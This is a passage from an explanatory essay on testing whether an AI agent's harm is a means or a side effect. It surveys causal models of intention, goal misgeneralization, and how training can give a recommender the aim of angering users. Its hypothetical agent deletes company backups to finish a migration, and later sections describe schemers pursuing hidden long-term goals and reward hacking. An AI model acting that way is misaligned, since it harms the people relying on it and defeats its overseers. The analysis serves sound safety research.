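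Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse that competes for the cheese. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy, which a model of one agent in a passive environment cannot represent. Game theory can represent this, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Neither measure solves this problem, which would affect any study of agents that negotiate or work together.

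Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their account, a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Dennett could accept much of this, since his patterns also depend on what an observer is looking for. But once the observer has fixed the variables and situations, how well a goal predicts the behaviour is not a matter of opinion. The critique therefore weakens the claim that a policy has one true goal much more than the claim that one goal predicts a given set of runs better than another. Rajcic and Søgaard also allow that the measures can be useful in suitable settings.

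### From ends to means

Suppose the migration agent faces a full disk in half of its runs. It deletes the folder whenever the disk is full and leaves it alone otherwise. MacDermott and colleagues' formula then gives these scores for three possible goals:

| What the agent is supposed to value | Score |
|---|---|
| A finished migration | 0.35 |
| The loss of the backups | 0 |
| The loss of the backups when the disk is full, and their survival when it is not | 0.69 |

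The first goal gets only half the maximum because the migration finishes anyway when there is room on the disk, so the goal predicts nothing in those runs. The third goal is contrived but fits the record perfectly. An observer could reject it as needlessly complicated, and MacDermott and colleagues mention complexity penalties as an option. Even so, each goal scores the same in case A, where backups filled the disk, as in case B, where temporary files did. If every run had started with a full disk, all three goals would have scored 0.69.

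The measure also doesn't reliably distinguish an end from a step towards it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a result only through an intermediate variable, the policy must score at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the result. An agent that deletes files only to free the space it needs for a migration will therefore score at least as high for freeing space as for finishing the migration. The scores don't show whether the agent wants the space for the migration or for its own sake.

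An experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a record of behaviour can mislead. The language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated a grid where a locked door blocked the way to the goal. It collected the key and reached the goal in every run, as it would if it were using the key as a means. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The runs with the door could not have revealed this, because a model drawn to keys would make the same moves there as one fetching the key to open the door.

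Arghal and colleagues note that an observer who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. For instance, the agent must pursue the goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to new settings, which is unlikely for language models. Even a correctly identified goal would not distinguish the two cases in the backup example, because the agent's goal in both is to finish the migration. An experimenter would have to change what the loss of the backups contributes, for example by freeing the space in advance, and see whether the agent still deletes them.

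## Causal tests of whether a harm is a means

Freeing the space in advance breaks one link between the deletion and the finished migration. Computer scientists have tried to work out formally which links an experimenter should break and what to infer from the agent's response. They start with a causal model.

### A graph of the decision

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from its direct causes. Factors outside the model enter as random inputs. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph, which must not contain loops. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a chosen value and leaves the other functions unchanged. For example, pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" changes the reading but not the weather, because no arrow runs from the needle to the weather.

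*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting causal questions by how much someone must know to answer them. Records of past runs can show that deletions and finished migrations go together. Predicting what happens if someone locks the backups also requires knowing which variables affect which. Working out how a particular run would have gone if the agent had waited requires knowing the functions that determine each variable from its causes.

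A causal influence model adds a decision and a utility to the graph. The decision has no function until the agent supplies one, which is its policy. The backup example then has these graphs:

- **Case A:** delete → backups lost → space free → migration finished → utility
- **Case B:** delete → temporary files gone → space free → migration finished → utility, with a separate arrow from delete → backups lost

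Suppose a finished migration is worth 1 to the agent. If the agent waits for the operator and the migration stays unfinished, the result is worth 0.2. The migration resumes by itself if space appears.

### Incentives to control a variable

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask whether an optimal agent could gain or lose utility through its decision's effect on a given variable. If so, the problem contains an instrumental control incentive on that variable. Formally, there is one on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, some decision d gives

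E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Both sides are conditional on the agent following π\* and on what it observes before deciding. The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility. On the left, X takes the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else still follows from the agent's actual decision.

In both cases the optimal policy is to delete the folder, which yields a utility of 1. Let d be waiting, so that the backups survive, and suppose the deletion's other effects still occur. In case A the surviving backups still fill the disk, and utility falls to 0.2. The two sides differ, so there is an incentive on the backups. In case B the temporary files are gone whether or not the backups survive, so utility stays at 1 and there is no incentive on the backups, even though every optimal policy destroys them.

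The graph can rule out an incentive without any numbers. An incentive on X requires a directed path (a chain of arrows) from the decision through X to utility, because without one either the agent cannot change X or changing X does not affect its utility. Everitt and colleagues also prove that any graph with such a path has an incentive on X under some choice of functions, so whether a particular problem has one depends on its functions.

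Their main safety example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts can change users' opinions, and users with stronger emotions may click more predictably, so a path runs from the posts through the opinions to the clicks. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions, which removes the path through changed opinions. In case A, a larger disk would have a similar effect, because free space would no longer depend on the backups.

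An instrumental control incentive is a property of the problem and is defined only in terms of optimal policies. It shows that an optimal agent's utility would depend on how its choice affects the backups. A trained policy may be far from optimal, or may delete large folders regardless of what this achieves, and the incentive in case A would be the same. Because the definition uses ≠, it also covers losses. If the agent earned utility for keeping backups safe, there would still be an incentive on them, but it would favour protecting them.

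The absence of an incentive does not rule out harm as a means either. Suppose the agent in case A could instead compress some old logs, which frees as much space and harms nobody. Compressing the logs is then also optimal, and after that, what happens to the backups no longer affects utility. The inequality fails for this optimal policy, which is enough to rule out an incentive on the backups. A policy that had learned to delete the backups might still delete them to make room.

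### What the agent acts for

A definition of intention has to refer to the agent's own choice. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends to affect an outcome if the agent would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. They test this by fixing the outcome at the value the action would give it, whichever action the agent takes. If some alternative action then becomes at least as good as the chosen one, the outcome was part of the agent's reason for acting.

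In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. If Louis values only Rufus's death, he would not plant the bomb if Rufus were certain to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. He therefore intends Rufus's death, and Sibella's is a side effect. But suppose Louis values both deaths equally, and either is enough to make the bomb worthwhile. If one death were guaranteed, he would still have a reason to cause the other, so under the simple test he intended neither. The definition therefore looks for a smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed together, would remove his reason to plant the bomb. In this case, the set contains both deaths.

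Whether an outcome counts as intended depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. A philanthropist can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or another that supports two schools and five clinics. He values schools and clinics equally and chooses the first. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics. If the list also includes the other programme, then under the definition he intends to support only the schools, because he would switch programmes if the five schools were going to be supported either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the list of alternatives, often a default such as doing nothing. In the backup example with compressible logs, the loss counts as intended when deletion is compared only with waiting, but not when compression is also on the list, because compression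 is already as good as deletion before any outcome is fixed.

We can know that an agent intended to affect a variable without knowing which value it wanted. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend to bring about death. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, the agent intends the best value it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender whose users sometimes fall asleep while the app keeps playing. The system gets its highest utility when this happens, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends only this kind of watching.

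Ward and colleagues therefore apply the test to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. In their informal version, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good. Formally, an agent following policy π intentionally causes a set of outcomes Y, compared with an alternative policy π̂, if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as π would make it]

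and no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. An outcome also counts as intended if it belongs to such a set. The experimenter fixes the outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent intends them, and that set of circumstances must be as small as possible too. Suppose a spy's false signals send enemy submarines into minefields. When a signal is lost and a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause it to do so.

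For the backup example, let π be deleting and π̂ be waiting:

| | Delete | Wait | Wait, with the backups' loss guaranteed | Is the loss intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | Yes, since 1 ≤ 1 |
| Case B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No, since 1 > 0.2 |

In case A, if the backups are going to disappear anyway, that will free the space, so the agent may as well wait. In case B, the temporary files would still fill the disk after the backups disappeared, so deleting is still much better than waiting. Guaranteeing the removal of the temporary files would raise the value of waiting to 1, so the agent intends that removal in case B.

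Without the requirement for a smallest set, an investigator could make any side effect look intended by grouping it with something useful. In case B, guaranteeing both the loss of the backups and the free space would also make waiting worth 1. But guaranteeing the free space alone would be enough, so the loss is not part of the agent's reason.

These calculations use the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues describe another Louis, who loses control of his car while driving to kill his uncle and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis does not intend that death, because he does not know who the pedestrian is. Likewise, an agent in case A that mistook the backups for old logs would intend to remove large files, but not to lose the company's backups. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that its decision actually causes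 in its own model.

They also prove that intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, which is a directed path from the decision through the outcome to utility. But the incentive is about what optimal policies could gain or lose, while intention is about why the agent chose this policy over an alternative.

### Testing intention through behaviour

Nobody can read a trained network's utility function or causal model directly, so Ward and colleagues offer a version that needs neither. They represent the agent as a rule that gives the policy it would adopt in each altered version of its environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the experimenter guarantees that outcome. As before, the test uses the smallest set of outcomes and circumstances that produces a change.

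This agrees with the utility-based definition if the agent is robustly optimal and departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain. A robustly optimal agent chooses a policy with the highest expected utility under every intervention.

Both assumptions matter in the backup example. In case B, deleting remains better after the backups' loss is certain, so an optimal agent keeps deleting. A suboptimal agent might stop by mistake because the backups are missing, and the test would wrongly classify their loss as intended. In case A, deleting and waiting both yield 1 once the loss is certain, so an optimal agent could do either. If it kept deleting, the test would fail to detect that the loss was intended, so the second assumption requires it to wait. A small penalty for running the command would also break the tie.

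Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to adapt to known local changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it, which supports the link between an agent's behaviour and its model. For example, a medical system that makes good decisions for many different patient populations without retraining must have learned how treatments and other factors affect health. But the proof applies only to agents that adapt well, so an investigator would first have to establish that the agent does. A policy may also keep deleting out of habit after the deletion has stopped being useful.

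*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, lists ordinary reasons why trained policies fall short of optimal. Training may stop too early, pursue several goals at once or take place in an environment slightly different from the real one. According to the thesis, an agent can still show an intention to reach an outcome if its policy is close to optimal for reaching it. This criterion is reasonable for ends, but like a goal-directedness score, it does not distinguish case A from case B.

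Ashton and Franklin mention another test from Duff, a test of failure, which checks whether the agent's action would have failed if the result had not come about. If the backups had survived the command, the agent in case A would have failed and the agent in case B would not have. The experimenter doesn't have to guarantee anything in advance, but still needs some behavioural sign of failure, such as a second attempt.

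Another way to avoid the assumptions is to examine the system's design. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but counts an outcome as intended if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. This test concerns the designers' reasons, so it could miss an agent that learned to delete backups to make room if its designer never thought about backups.

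### Two agents in CoinRun

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

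Ward and colleagues interpret this agent as not intending to get the coin, because it continued to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it. They could not check every set of outcomes that included the coin, so the result shows only that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the agent's policy. An agent trained with coins in many places went to the coin wherever it was and did not head for the end when a coin was in front of it, so this second agent did intend to get the coin.

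Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalisation improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Even the agent trained with every coin at the end of the level was weakly sensitive to coins, which a yes-or-no test would hide. It missed fewer coins in the random levels than an agent that could not see them would have.

The experiment is good evidence against the obvious explanation that the first agent ran right to get the coin. It is weaker evidence about what the agent was running for. Langosco and colleagues considered that it might be heading for the tall wall at the end, but their further experiments favoured a tendency to move right. The second agent went to coins in many different places, which is better evidence that it was pursuing the coin than its change of route is. Reaching the coin ended the episode in the training levels, so if the same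 rule applied in the test, the agent had no opportunity to continue.

### GPT-4 and the guaranteed outcome

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. They compared its answers to a prompt with and without an added sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and counted a difference in meaning as a change of policy. In one dialogue, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

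In another dialogue, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user suggested an apple, so it had not been trying to make the user say "apple".

Another version comes closest to testing for a means. The researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, towards "banana", which is the pattern the definition predicts for an intermediate step. But GPT-4 had been told about the step and stated the plan in its reasoning, so the dialogue does not show that the test can find a means when there is no explicit plan.

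The test seems to fail in the most instructive dialogue. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the model's behaviour, so a naive application of the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

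Ward and colleagues offer two explanations for GPT-4's refusal. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. They suggest that in the second case the test may be right, because teaching the user could have been intentional. The refusal does not establish this, because if the added sentence changed what GPT-4 gave weight to, the refusal is weak evidence of why it had translated the text before. An experimenter could name C-4 without claiming that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the refusal would not depend on the user's knowledge.

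### Problems with trained policies

The C-4 dialogue shows how hard it is to change an outcome without changing anything else. In a causal model, an intervention changes only one variable and its effects. A language model receives the intervention as text, and that text can also reveal a danger or shift the model's priorities. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that responses can depend subtly on the prompt.

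File systems have the same problem. To guarantee the loss of the backups in case A, an experimenter could remove them before the run, but this would also free disk space, so the error message would never appear. A policy that deletes the folder by reflex whenever it sees that message would then delete nothing, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had originally deleted the backups as a means. A better experiment would keep the message by filling the disk with other files, and would move the backups to a second disk, where deleting them would not free space on the first. That policy would still delete them, but an agent that had checked where they were would have no reason to. Later experiments on language-model agents vary the circumstances in similar ways.

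Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat qualifies, since it leaves the heater off if something else guarantees a warm room. They consider the definition more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a rational agent. But how well the migration agent fits that model is much of what the investigator wants to find out.

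The agent's causal graph is usually unknown as well. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine how much an observer can predict about an agent that acts optimally on a causal model the observer cannot see. They imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work in its training environment. The observer wants to predict which treatment it would choose for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that match all the training data. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, and so cannot predict its choice.

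The agent's behaviour is easier to predict if the new situation was common in training or the observer has seen the agent in several environments, because fewer models are then possible. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice, whatever the agent did before. Prediction is also impossible if the agent's real goal could differ in any way from the one the observer measures. The migration agent's logs may therefore not be enough to predict what it would do with free space, so someone has to run the experiment. Even then, the result supports a claim about means only if the experimenter's graph resembles the agent's.

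Finally, whether a harm counts as a means can depend on which variables the causal graph uses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which someone can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track that loops back to the main one. A man is on the side track, and the trolley will stop when it hits him. If the graph has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, only the collision stops the trolley, so the person who diverts it intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends his death.

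Whether a harm counts as a means can depend on how the variables are chosen, which is the closeness problem in mathematical form. The calculation for case A treated removing the backups and losing them as one variable. If they are separate variables, removing the backups both frees the space and causes their loss, but the loss does not cause the space to be freed, so it counts as a side effect. The earlier rule that erasing the only copy of something is the same event as losing it justifies using one variable, but that rule does not come from the mathematics.

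Choosing different variables can also stop an end from counting as intended. Suppose studying lowers a student's utility by 1, good grades raise it by 10, and the job they lead to raises it by another 10. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would have no reason to study, because the job follows from them, but if she were guaranteed only the job, she would still study for the grades. The smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee removes her reason to study therefore contains only the grades, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that their definition implies she does not intend to get the job. Ward and colleagues' definition also requires a smallest set, so it gives the same result. Adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, separate from the grades, makes the job count as intended again.

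### Discovering intentions from data

In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) try to infer from data whether an agent is acting and what its goal is. They compare the system the agent has changed with a copy showing what would have happened without the agent. The agent sets its action to f(y), where y is the value some later variable would have had if the agent had done nothing. For example, a person turns on the heater because the room would otherwise be cold.

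Their method for detecting agents is to look for correlations that the causal graph cannot explain. For example, a graph might show that the weather and the heater both affect a room's temperature but not each other. If the heater is on in bad weather and off in good weather, someone may be watching the temperature and adjusting the heater. Alternatively, the graph could be missing an automatic link between the weather and the heater, which would produce the same correlation.

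An experimenter can discover an agent's aim by changing the effects of its action one at a time. For example, smoking causes pleasure and leaves tar in the lungs. If people stop smoking when it no longer gives them pleasure, but continue when it no longer leaves tar, they smoke for the pleasure. Compagno and Zennaro prove that this method works for simple causal graphs in which one action has separate effects, and demonstrate it on simulated data. Testing every combination of effects quickly becomes impractical in larger graphs.

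They criticise earlier approaches, including Ward and colleagues', for creating loops in the graph by treating intentions as ordinary causes, but Ward and colleagues' models exclude loops by definition. The more useful difference is that f need not be optimal, so the agent can be biased or have limited computing power. The method still assumes that the agent knows the true causal graph and acts before background conditions change much.

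Case B fits the smoking example well because the deletion affects the temporary files and the backups separately. In case A, the effects form a chain. If the agent stops deleting when space comes free in some other way, it is responding to the space or to something that follows from it. The loss of the backups then counts as a means because it lies on the path from the deletion to that result. But f could equally describe a reflex triggered by an error message. Finding f would show what the agent responds to, but not whether it has that response because deleting files frees space, which depends partly on how the agent acquired the response.

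## Purposes that belong to training and purposes that belong to the policy

A system can acquire a response because of what the response achieves without representing that achievement. Suppose a video service trains a recommender, using the total time each user spends watching over three months as the reward. Some versions of the recommender tend to follow a political video with a slightly angrier one. Their users gradually come to prefer angry videos, which hold their attention for longer, so watch time goes up and training strengthens the tendency. The company then freezes the weights and releases the recommender, which takes in the last twenty videos a user watched and outputs the next one. Suppose also that nothing inside the recommender represents the change in users' tastes or how that change affects watch time.

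The change in taste helps explain the recommender's behavior, much as it would explain the behavior of a human editor who set out to make the audience angrier. Unlike the editor, the released recommender does not have that change in mind. If the purpose belongs only to training, removing angry videos from the catalogue may be enough to stop the harm. A policy that chose videos for their effect on taste might replace them with others that had the same effect.

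### Functions that come from a history

In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause makes the trigger produce that effect. A fall in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heating, and the structuring cause is whatever led someone to wire it that way. In a trained video recommender, the user's last twenty videos trigger the next recommendation, and the rewards during training are the structuring cause.

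Dretske thought that learning could turn mere behaviour into action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings food, so the state comes to cause pecking, partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. For Dretske, the state now represents the pellets, and the pecking is an action.

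Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) explains functions in terms of selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived and reproduced, so only pumping is the heart's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories in which functions also help determine what a mental state represents.

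We can therefore separate means from side effects without looking for a plan. If the recommender's users also sleep less, and their tiredness makes no difference to watch time, the lost sleep is a side effect, like the heart's thumping noise. The change in taste is more like the pumping, because it helps explain why training kept the behaviour.

Butlin asks when a whole system has a goal, as opposed to having parts with functions. An image classifier learns by comparing each answer with the correct label, and its answers have no effect on which image comes next. A reinforcement learner can benefit from an action that only pays off later. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

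R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose recommending an angry video brings no immediate reward (R = 0) but leads to a state where the best action has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for recommending the video is 4, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The estimate goes up because of what the video makes possible later.

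Butlin argues that a system is an agent with goals if it produces its outputs as a result of learning that was sensitive to the later benefits of those outputs. A frozen policy still qualifies, because that learning explains its outputs. A language model trained only to predict the next word doesn't qualify, because its outputs during that training have no effect on its later inputs. Developers now also reward language-model agents for completing multi-step tasks, which seems to satisfy his condition.

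The released recommender therefore has a goal on this account. But Butlin says he isn't trying to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. A pure habit can have a goal in his sense if the right kind of learning produced it. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which also search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The released recommender doesn't search ahead in this way.

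### An identical network with no history

Suppose a random number generator produced exactly the recommender's weights. The two networks would make the same recommendations and change users' tastes in the same way, but no reward would explain the accidental network's behavior. Philosophers discuss a similar case called Swampman, a perfect replica of a living person that emerges by chance from a swamp. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the intuition that Swampman has thoughts like anyone else, which counts against Millikan's and Dretske's theories. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

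Accidental copies of networks won't occur in practice, but companies do imitate networks deliberately. A company might train a smaller network to reproduce the recommender's outputs and release that instead. Butlin holds that such an imitator is not an agent, even if it behaves identically, because it learned only by comparing its outputs with targets. That seems too strict if the question is why users' tastes are changing. The recommender's outputs became targets partly because they changed tastes, and on Millikan's approach the imitator could inherit the function of changing them.

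The accidental network would react to every new situation exactly as the trained one does. Someone who already knew how the weights responded to each input would therefore learn nothing more about future recommendations from how the weights came about. Investigators never know this much about a real network, so its training is still useful evidence of how it will behave. The origin also matters for responsibility, since a company that rewarded a change in taste cannot treat that change as an accident of the software.

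### Systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

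0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, and the mouse has had the chance to learn this, it should switch. It should also switch if the ice makes it slip the wrong way most of the time.

Kenton and colleagues' method can also distinguish means from ends in this example. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a way to reach the cheese. The method requires a suitable set of variables. If a modeller leaves out what an agent ultimately values but includes something that causes it, that cause can look like the end. A study of the recommender that measured tastes but not watch time could make this mistake.

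To test the recommender, an experimenter could build a simulated audience that grows bored with angry videos and train a new recommender on it. If the new recommender avoids angry videos, the training process has adapted. The experimenter could then make watch time independent of taste and vary how tastes respond to videos. If training produces the same policy however tastes respond, the change in taste mattered in training only as a means to watch time.

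The released recommender would fail the same test. It would keep recommending angry videos to the audience that gets bored, because its weights are fixed and its input doesn't indicate what has changed. Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat the same way. The thermostat does not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They conclude that the training process is generally an agent, while the policy it produces generally is not.

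They also use this idea to criticise Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions. If engineers build that model from records of past users, it may already reflect how recommendations changed those users' opinions. In that case, if the recommendations had influenced those users differently, the model and the policy would have been different too. The original causal graph showed no incentive to change opinions because it left out how the engineers obtained the model.

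A policy can adapt its behaviour even when its weights are fixed. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree and timescale. A species may grow thicker fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They note that language models can learn some things from the prompt. If someone tells the migration agent that the backups are on another disk and the agent stops deleting them, it has adapted without further training. This is evidence that the policy itself has a purpose. The recommender could not provide such evidence, because its only input is which videos a user watched.

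### Selection for benefits that a learner ignores

An early experiment shows how a purpose can belong to training even when the policy is far too simple to represent it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they will later receive. An incentive to change that data may be present without the learning method responding to it. In their terms, the method reveals the incentive if, with enough capacity and experience, it would learn the behaviour more often than by chance.

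In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but reduces the reward on the next move by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to zero, so training used only the immediate reward. Agents should therefore have learned to defect, and under ordinary training they almost always did.

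The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that happened to cooperate tended to have cooperated on the previous move too, so it scored well and the algorithm copied it. Cooperation spread because of its later benefits, even though each policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. That number cannot represent the next move or the reason for cooperating.

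As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. Cooperation fell to nearly the level seen under ordinary training, although in one setting with ten learners, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Even without a population, Q-learning with γ at zero kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which earned 0, with defecting after defection, which earned −0.5. It therefore credited the current move with a reward that depended on the previous one. An observer who saw only the cooperation could not tell whether it came from this error or from selection by the population.

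Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected both readers' interests and which readers stayed. They ran 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders. Population-based training made predictions more accurate than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Moving recommenders between groups of readers did not solve the problem here. The simulation assumed that recommendations change readers, so it is evidence about the effect of the training method, not about how easily real readers change.

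### Several motives from the same rewards

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a policy need not be seeking reward even when reward explains why it behaves as it does. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot that earns reward for collecting trash might acquire a circuit that makes it grab any trash near the centre of its view. Reward would have shaped the circuit without being represented in it. The argument doesn't rule out a network that learns to seek reward.

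Training could also produce a network that searches for good actions itself. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call such a network a mesa-optimizer and warn that its objective may differ from the one used in training. They contrast it with a bottle cap, which people designed to keep water in but which does not search for ways to do so. A recommender that internally compared videos by their effect on taste would have an explicit plan in the interpretability researcher's sense, even if the plan never appeared in its output. High reward alone would not show whether the recommender worked this way.

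Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, set out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), describes what the rewards leave open. It treats an AI's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Several kinds of motive can do equally well:

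- **Fitness-seekers** pursue reward, or something closely tied to being selected, for its own sake.
- **Schemers** pursue selection because it will help them achieve some other, long-term goal after release.
- **Kludges** are mixtures of narrower motives and habits that happen to earn high reward in the training environments.

A recommender of any of these kinds could learn to follow political videos with angrier ones. Only some of them would do so to change users' tastes, and a kludge might have just the habit, without that aim. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, stresses that motives that produce the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour after release.

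The rewards don't determine which motive develops. A network may be more likely to learn a motive that it can represent simply or apply quickly, and what it learned from text before reward training also matters. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably never learn some forms of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) because they don't try them during training. So an investigator who finds that training would have rewarded a harmful strategy still has to show that the model learned it.

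### From training records to a claim about the policy

For the recommender, an investigator would first need evidence that the change in taste caused the higher rewards. People might also have watched angry videos for longer on the same day, in which case training could have favoured those videos even if nobody's tastes had changed. Retraining the recommender on a simulated audience with fixed tastes would help separate these explanations. If it learned the same behaviour, the change in taste would not be needed to explain it and could be a side effect of training as well.

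If the behaviour disappeared, the change in taste was probably a means for the training process. Whether it was also a means for the policy depends on how varied the training was. If angrier videos raised watch time for every user, a fixed habit would get as much reward as a policy that responded to how the videos changed each person's taste. But suppose angry videos made some users watch more and drove others away, and early signs of each reaction appeared in their viewing histories. A recommender that did well with both groups must have learned to respond to those signs. This would be evidence that the policy is sensitive to whether changing a user's taste increases watch time, at least for the kinds of user in its training. The evidence would be stronger if the signs came in many forms, because a few fixed rules could not cover them all.

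For a language-model agent, the absence of a relevant reward in training is weaker evidence that a harm was not a means. The model can learn from ordinary text that deleting large files frees disk space. It might delete the backups for that reason the first time it encounters a full disk, even if training never rewarded a deletion.

Training records also describe the policy only up to its release. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that motives may change during deployment, for example when one instance of a model writes a new goal into a memory that other instances read. An investigator would then need that memory as well as the training records.

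## Habits that outlast the purpose they were learned for

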